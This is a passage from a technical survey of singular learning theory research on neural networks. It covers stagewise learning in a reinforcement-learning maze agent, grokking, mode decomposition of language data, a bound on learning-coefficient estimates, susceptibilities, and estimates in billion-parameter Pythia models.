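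Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues tested the idea most directly in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026). They extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible one, replaces loss. They restated the hypothesis and derived from it that regret should fall in sudden steps and that the LLC should rise at each step.

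Their agent was a simulated mouse looking for cheese in a grid of 11 by 11 open cells. The cheese was in the top-left corner more often than it would be by chance. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Next it headed for the top-left region but passed through the cheese when it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Both predictions held at these transitions. Within the last stage, however, the estimated LLC gradually fell in every run while the mouse's behaviour barely changed, so a change in the LLC doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has learned to do something new.

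Elliott and colleagues also did not sample the posterior, and they call the precise relationship between it and SGD an open problem. Their experiment and the one on transformers, both from papers Murfet co-wrote, show that the pattern of falling loss and rising LLC extends beyond the toy network. Neither experiment establishes that a matching Bayesian transition took place.

### Grokking as a possible exception

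Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied it in small networks that learn modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution to a generalising one with a lower LLC. Both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly.

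This is the opposite of the change in complexity in Chen's toy network. Between solutions of equal loss, the posterior can switch from the complex one to the simple one only if the constant terms favour the complex one. If the solutions differ by Δλ in LLC and the constants favour the complex one by Δc, the switch occurs at n = exp(Δc/Δλ). The hypothesis could therefore be consistent with grokking, but only by relying on the constant terms, which Chen and colleagues describe as poorly understood.

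Cullen and colleagues did not test whether ordinary training follows the Bayesian transitions. They cite the 2023 paper as earlier work on a toy model and explicitly decline to equate sample size with training time, because grokking happens on a fixed set of data. They use the LLC to compare the two solutions, and treat when training moves from one to the other as a separate question about SGD. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that in modular addition the theory's large-n formulas fail even for Bayesian learning. If so, researchers could not use the formulas alone to determine whether grokking has a Bayesian antecedent, and would have to sample the posterior, as Chen and colleagues did for the polygons.

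## Patterns in language data and what the learning coefficient measures

The toy network had known critical points, so Chen and colleagues knew where to measure the LLC. The definition of the LLC requires a minimum of the loss, and a trained language model is probably not at one, yet LLC estimates for such models look stable. In 2024 Hoogland, Murfet and others speculated that the estimator measures the geometry of some other function that has a critical point at the trained parameters. In their 2025 paper, Chen and Murfet propose that this function could be the loss on a simplified version of the data that keeps the strong patterns and drops the weak ones.

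### Modes of a data distribution

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chen and Murfet fix a context length k and a continuation length l, and consider q(y|x), the probability that the continuation y follows the context x in the data. These probabilities form a matrix with one column per context and one row per continuation. As a linear map, the matrix sends each context to a distribution over continuations.

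Some contexts are far more common than others, so the paper weights them. In effect, it multiplies each column by the square root of its context's probability, which gives the entries

q(y|x) √q(x)

Singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, then breaks this matrix into a sum of simple layers. Each layer combines a pattern over contexts, a pattern over continuations and a singular value, which measures the layer's strength. Chen and Murfet call these layers modes.

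The simplest case is what they call an absolute bigram, two sequences x and y that occur only together. The only nonzero entry in column x and row y is then the one where they meet, √q(x), and that entry is the singular value. If the pair has probability 0.0001, its mode has singular value 0.01.

Other modes describe contrasts. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, use the example of a full stop, which can be followed by a capitalised word or a new line. Suppose a capitalised word follows 80% of the time in half of the contexts and 20% of the time in the other half. The stronger mode, with singular value 0.71, gives each continuation a probability of 50% in every context. The weaker mode, with singular value 0.42, distinguishes the two kinds of context by shifting 30 percentage points towards the capitalised word in one and towards the new line in the other.

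To simplify real data, Chen and Murfet rank the modes by singular value and drop those below a chosen cutoff. The remaining sum can contain negative "probabilities", so they define the effective distribution as the closest probability distribution that the remaining modes can express. They measure closeness with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one distribution is from another.

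This definition can fail for absolute bigrams, the paper's leading example. If the cutoff removes an absolute bigram xy, the remaining modes give zero weight to every continuation of x, so they cannot define a probability distribution. The paper mentions a simpler construction that sets negative values to zero and rescales, but in this case it would divide zero by zero. In general, the definition works only if the continuation pattern of every dropped mode sums to zero, as it does for the contrast after a full stop. The main theorem does not depend on this condition, because its proof works for any two probability distributions that are close enough in the required senses.

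### Modes in real text

In a collective bigram, a more common pattern, every context in a set S always leads to the same continuation y, and y never follows anything else. Lemma 5.6 of the paper gives its mode the singular value √q(y) · √|S|, where |S| is the number of contexts. However, the paper's definitions appear to give √q(y) alone, because after weighting, row y contains √q(s) for each context s in S, and the squares of these entries add up to q(y).

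The lemma's formula cannot be right in general, because the squares of the singular values add up to at most 1. For a continuation with probability 0.01 and 400 possible contexts, the lemma gives a singular value of 2, while the corrected formula gives 0.1. The extra factor comes from a context vector of the wrong length. The main theorem does not use the lemma, but the correction changes how to interpret a mode, because its strength depends on how often the pattern occurs and not on how many contexts share it.

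Chen and Murfet also decomposed real text from the Pile, a large public collection of documents for training language models. They sampled between 15,000 and 25,000 documents, depending on sequence length, discarded rare sequences and computed the 100 strongest modes. With one-token contexts, the strongest mode links words such as "Additionally" and "Similarly" to a comma. With two-token contexts, one mode links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the word "to", and another links phrases such as "(ii" to a closing bracket. Many modes for longer sequences involve new lines and punctuation.

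These decompositions leave out the weighting by context frequency. Without it, m contexts that always lead to the same continuation produce a singular value of √m, whether they are common or rare. The mode for "to" has a singular value of 46.18, which corresponds to about 2,100 contexts. In these examples, the method finds recognisable patterns in English but ranks them by a different standard from the theory's. Chen and Murfet did not estimate an LLC on truncated text, so the decompositions do not test the theorem.

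### A bound on the difference between two estimates

Theorem 7.4 compares two LLC estimates at the same trained parameters w*, one using the full data and the other using the effective distribution. Both SGLD runs start from the same point and add the same random noise, so any difference between them comes from the data.

The theorem makes two assumptions, which must hold everywhere the samplers go:

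- **Gradient insensitivity:** the gradients of the two population losses differ by less than A.
- **Log-probability insensitivity:** the two population losses themselves differ by less than B.

When A is small, the network has almost no gradient towards the dropped modes. This might happen if the network has no capacity left to memorise rare pairs, or if it has not yet learned the broad distinctions that finer ones depend on.

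The proof tracks the distance between the two samplers. At each step, the difference in data can push them apart by an amount proportional to nβA, while the localising spring, of strength γ, pulls them together. Once the samplers are at different points, their gradients also differ because of the distance between them, by at most the Lipschitz constant M per unit of distance. If γ exceeds nβM, the spring's pull outweighs this effect, and the samplers stay within A / (γ/nβ − M) of each other.

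A second Lipschitz constant, Q, limits how much the loss can change per unit of distance, and so converts the separation into a difference in loss. B enters twice, once for the sampled losses and once for the loss at w*. With a constant step size, and ignoring error terms that vanish for large samples, the two estimates differ by less than

nβQA / (γ/nβ − M) + 2nβB

For experiments on the open language model Pythia-6.9B, Chen and Murfet report nβ = 10 and γ = 300. They consider Q below 10 reasonable because gradient norms in training runs of models with 7 and 70 billion parameters stayed below 10 except for rare spikes. With Q = 10 and an illustrative M = 20, the bound is 10A + 20B, so A = 0.05 and B = 0.025 would be enough to guarantee that the estimates agree to within 1.

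The B term is probably larger than necessary. Any constant difference between the two losses cancels in the estimator, but the proof counts it twice.

### Inverse temperature as resolution

Both terms of the bound grow with β, so keeping the same guarantee at a higher β requires smaller A and B, which generally means the cutoff can remove fewer modes. Chen and Murfet therefore describe the inverse temperature β as a control on resolution, with low values capturing coarse patterns and high values adding finer ones.

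Suppose a rare pair of sequences has probability 0.0001 and the model guesses the continuation evenly among 50,000 tokens. Its loss is about 10.8 each time the pair occurs, so the pair adds about 0.001 to the average loss. The sampler multiplies loss by nβ, so learning the pair perfectly would change the exponent of the posterior by about 1 at nβ = 1,000 but by only 0.01 at nβ = 10, too little to have much effect on the samples.

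In practice β can't vary freely, because the theorem also requires M to be less than γ/nβ. With γ = 300, Q = 10 and M = 20, the bound changes quickly:

| nβ | M must be below | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 1.25A + 10B |
| 10 | 30 | 10A + 20B |
| 14 | 21.4 | 98A + 28B |
| 20 | 15 | none |

The result is also only an upper bound, so it can guarantee that two estimates are close at low β, but not that they move apart at high β. The claim that a higher inverse temperature reveals finer modes is an interpretation of the bound, and the paper does not test it.

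### How realistic the assumptions are

The condition on M is the easiest to compare with real networks. M is at least the greatest curvature of the loss in the region, and at the Pythia settings it must be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no measurements for large transformers. The closest figure they cite is a top Hessian eigenvalue of 150, for a trained image network with only 270,000 parameters. They suggest halving nβ and doubling γ, which would raise the limit to 120.

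The proof may rely on stronger assumptions than necessary here. It treats every difference in gradient as pushing the samplers apart, but where the loss curves upwards, the gradients pull them back together. Large positive curvature would then be harmless as long as the steps were small, and only strong downward curvature would be a problem.

The condition has another consequence, which is clearest for a loss that is exactly quadratic with its minimum at w*. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the expected estimate in this case as

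½ Σ nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

where the sum runs over the curvatures μ in each direction. Each curved direction should contribute ½ to the true LLC. But Theorem 7.4 requires nβμ to be less than γ, so each contributes less than ¼ to the estimate. In the range where the theorem applies, the spring has a stronger influence on the samples than the loss does, and it would be surprising if the estimate depended much on fine details of the data.

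Chen and Murfet argue that A and B are small but do not measure either. Their argument for B assumes that the dropped modes are all absolute bigrams and that long sequences become exponentially rare. If the vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens and each token carries at least one bit of information, the argument works for next-token prediction with contexts longer than 33 tokens. Under these assumptions, however, the dropped sequences together make up fewer than four in a million sequences. The argument therefore covers patterns that almost never occur, which is a much weaker result than insensitivity to everything the model has failed to learn.

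The proof also requires batches large enough for each batch gradient to be close to its average over the whole distribution, but SGLD is useful because it works with small batches. Chen and Murfet call this a weakness in their treatment. They expect the errors to average out over many steps but leave a proof to future work.

Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem does not fully solve the original puzzle. It shows that the estimator cannot distinguish the full loss from the truncated one, but it does not show that w* is a minimum of the truncated loss. Chen and Murfet say only that this is more reasonable to expect, since a network could well have settled with respect to the patterns it has already learned.

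Another possible explanation does not involve modes. Ji and colleagues calculate what happens when the sampler starts away from the minimum of a quadratic loss. At nβ = 10 and γ = 300, a direction with curvature 1 contributes negatively to the estimate once the starting loss is about 0.025 above its minimum. A large network has many directions, and positive contributions from most of them could hide negative ones from the rest. The estimate would then look stable even if w* were not a minimum of any simplified loss.

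### Susceptibilities

Researchers have so far used modes mainly to study susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to small changes in the data. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Murfet also co-authored, introduced susceptibilities in the same month as Chen and Murfet's paper.

To define a susceptibility, they mix a small share h of other data, such as computer code, into the training distribution. This shifts the posterior. They then choose one component of the network and look at the average rise in loss when only that component's weights vary. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes with h, divided by nβ. It is closely related to the rate at which the component's own LLC changes as the data change. Baker and colleagues show that it equals a covariance under the original posterior:

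χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here φ is the component's rise in loss and ΔL is the difference in loss between the new and old data. The researchers can therefore estimate χ by running SGLD around the existing network, without retraining it on the new mixture.

They tested the method on a transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. They measured how each head responded to many tokens in context and looked for the main directions of variation. The largest direction was nearly the same for all heads. The next accounted for less than 2% of the variance, but it separated the heads of a known "induction circuit" from the others in all four training runs. This circuit continues repeated sequences, so if "u v" appeared earlier and "u" appears again, it predicts "v".

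In the theory, Baker and colleagues write the table of responses as a product of two matrices, one for how much each change in the data involves each mode, and one for how strongly each component responds to each mode. They cannot observe either matrix, because finding all the modes of natural text is intractable, so they analyze the responses to try to infer combinations of modes indirectly. Their sampling settings, nβ = 30 and γ = 300, would satisfy the condition in Theorem 7.4 only if M were below 10.

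*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) followed susceptibilities through the training of a model of the same size. Gordon and colleagues then applied the approach to Pythia-14M. They derived each token's response as a weighted sum of the model's responses to Chen and Murfet's modes, so tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar responses. They found 510 clusters among 780,000 examples. Asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for italics fell into different clusters, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared one.

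About half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders, a different interpretability method, had found in a larger Pythia model. The clusters also persisted when the researchers recomputed the responses in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. These results are good evidence that the responses reflect real patterns in text, but weaker evidence about modes, because Gordon and colleagues did not compute the modes either, and other accounts of how networks group similar tokens would also predict clusters.

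In *Patterning* (2026), George Wang and Murfet reversed the procedure, using the mode decomposition to derive changes to the training data that should produce a chosen change in the network. By giving more or less weight to certain examples, they made the induction circuit form earlier or later in a small language model. This intervention is a stronger test than a correlation. But they chose the examples using measured susceptibilities rather than computed modes, and part of their reasoning assumes that SGD finds solutions with high posterior probability.

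### Estimates in billion-parameter models

According to Baker and colleagues, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), by Urdshals, Lau and others, established LLC estimation for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Its sampler adapts the step size for each parameter, as does the one Gordon and colleagues used. Theorem 7.4 assumes that all parameters share a single step size at each step, so it does not directly cover these estimates.

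Ji and colleagues examined the estimator itself more closely, studying Pythia-1B at 154 points in its training on a task that requires closing nested brackets correctly. They do not cite Chen and Murfet, but they avoid the missing minimum in a different way. They replaced the loss on the data with the KL divergence from the model's own current predictions. This divergence is exactly zero at the trained parameters w*, so it has a true minimum there, and nothing has to be removed from the data.

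Measurements by Ji and colleagues support part of the idea that temperature sets the resolution. Near the trained parameters, the estimate counted directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold, and the threshold fell as the inverse temperature rose. Because there was no gap between curved and flat directions, the count kept growing, by about sixteenfold over a hundredfold increase in inverse temperature at a fixed sampling radius. An LLC estimate for a model like this therefore means little without the temperature used to produce it. However, Ji and colleagues measured resolution in terms of curvature and did not examine whether the newly counted directions corresponded to weaker modes in the data.

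They also found that SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A spring strong enough to prevent this left the samples with almost no information about the loss. The large movement is also a problem for Theorem 7.4, because the constants A, B and M must hold across the whole region the sampler visits and are harder to keep small when that region is larger.

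When Ji and colleagues kept the samples within a region where predictions barely changed, the LLC estimates for the model's 144 components agreed fairly well with how much each component mattered for the bracket task (rank correlation 0.64). On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. The estimates may thus depend heavily on the choice of data, as Chen and Murfet's theory would suggest. But the lower figure is hard to interpret because the researchers had not identified the components responsible for the task in natural text.

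None of these studies compares an LLC estimate on full data with one on data that lacks the weaker modes. An artificial language with a small vocabulary would make this comparison possible, because researchers could compute every mode exactly, measure A and B, and vary the inverse temperature to see when the two estimates differ.
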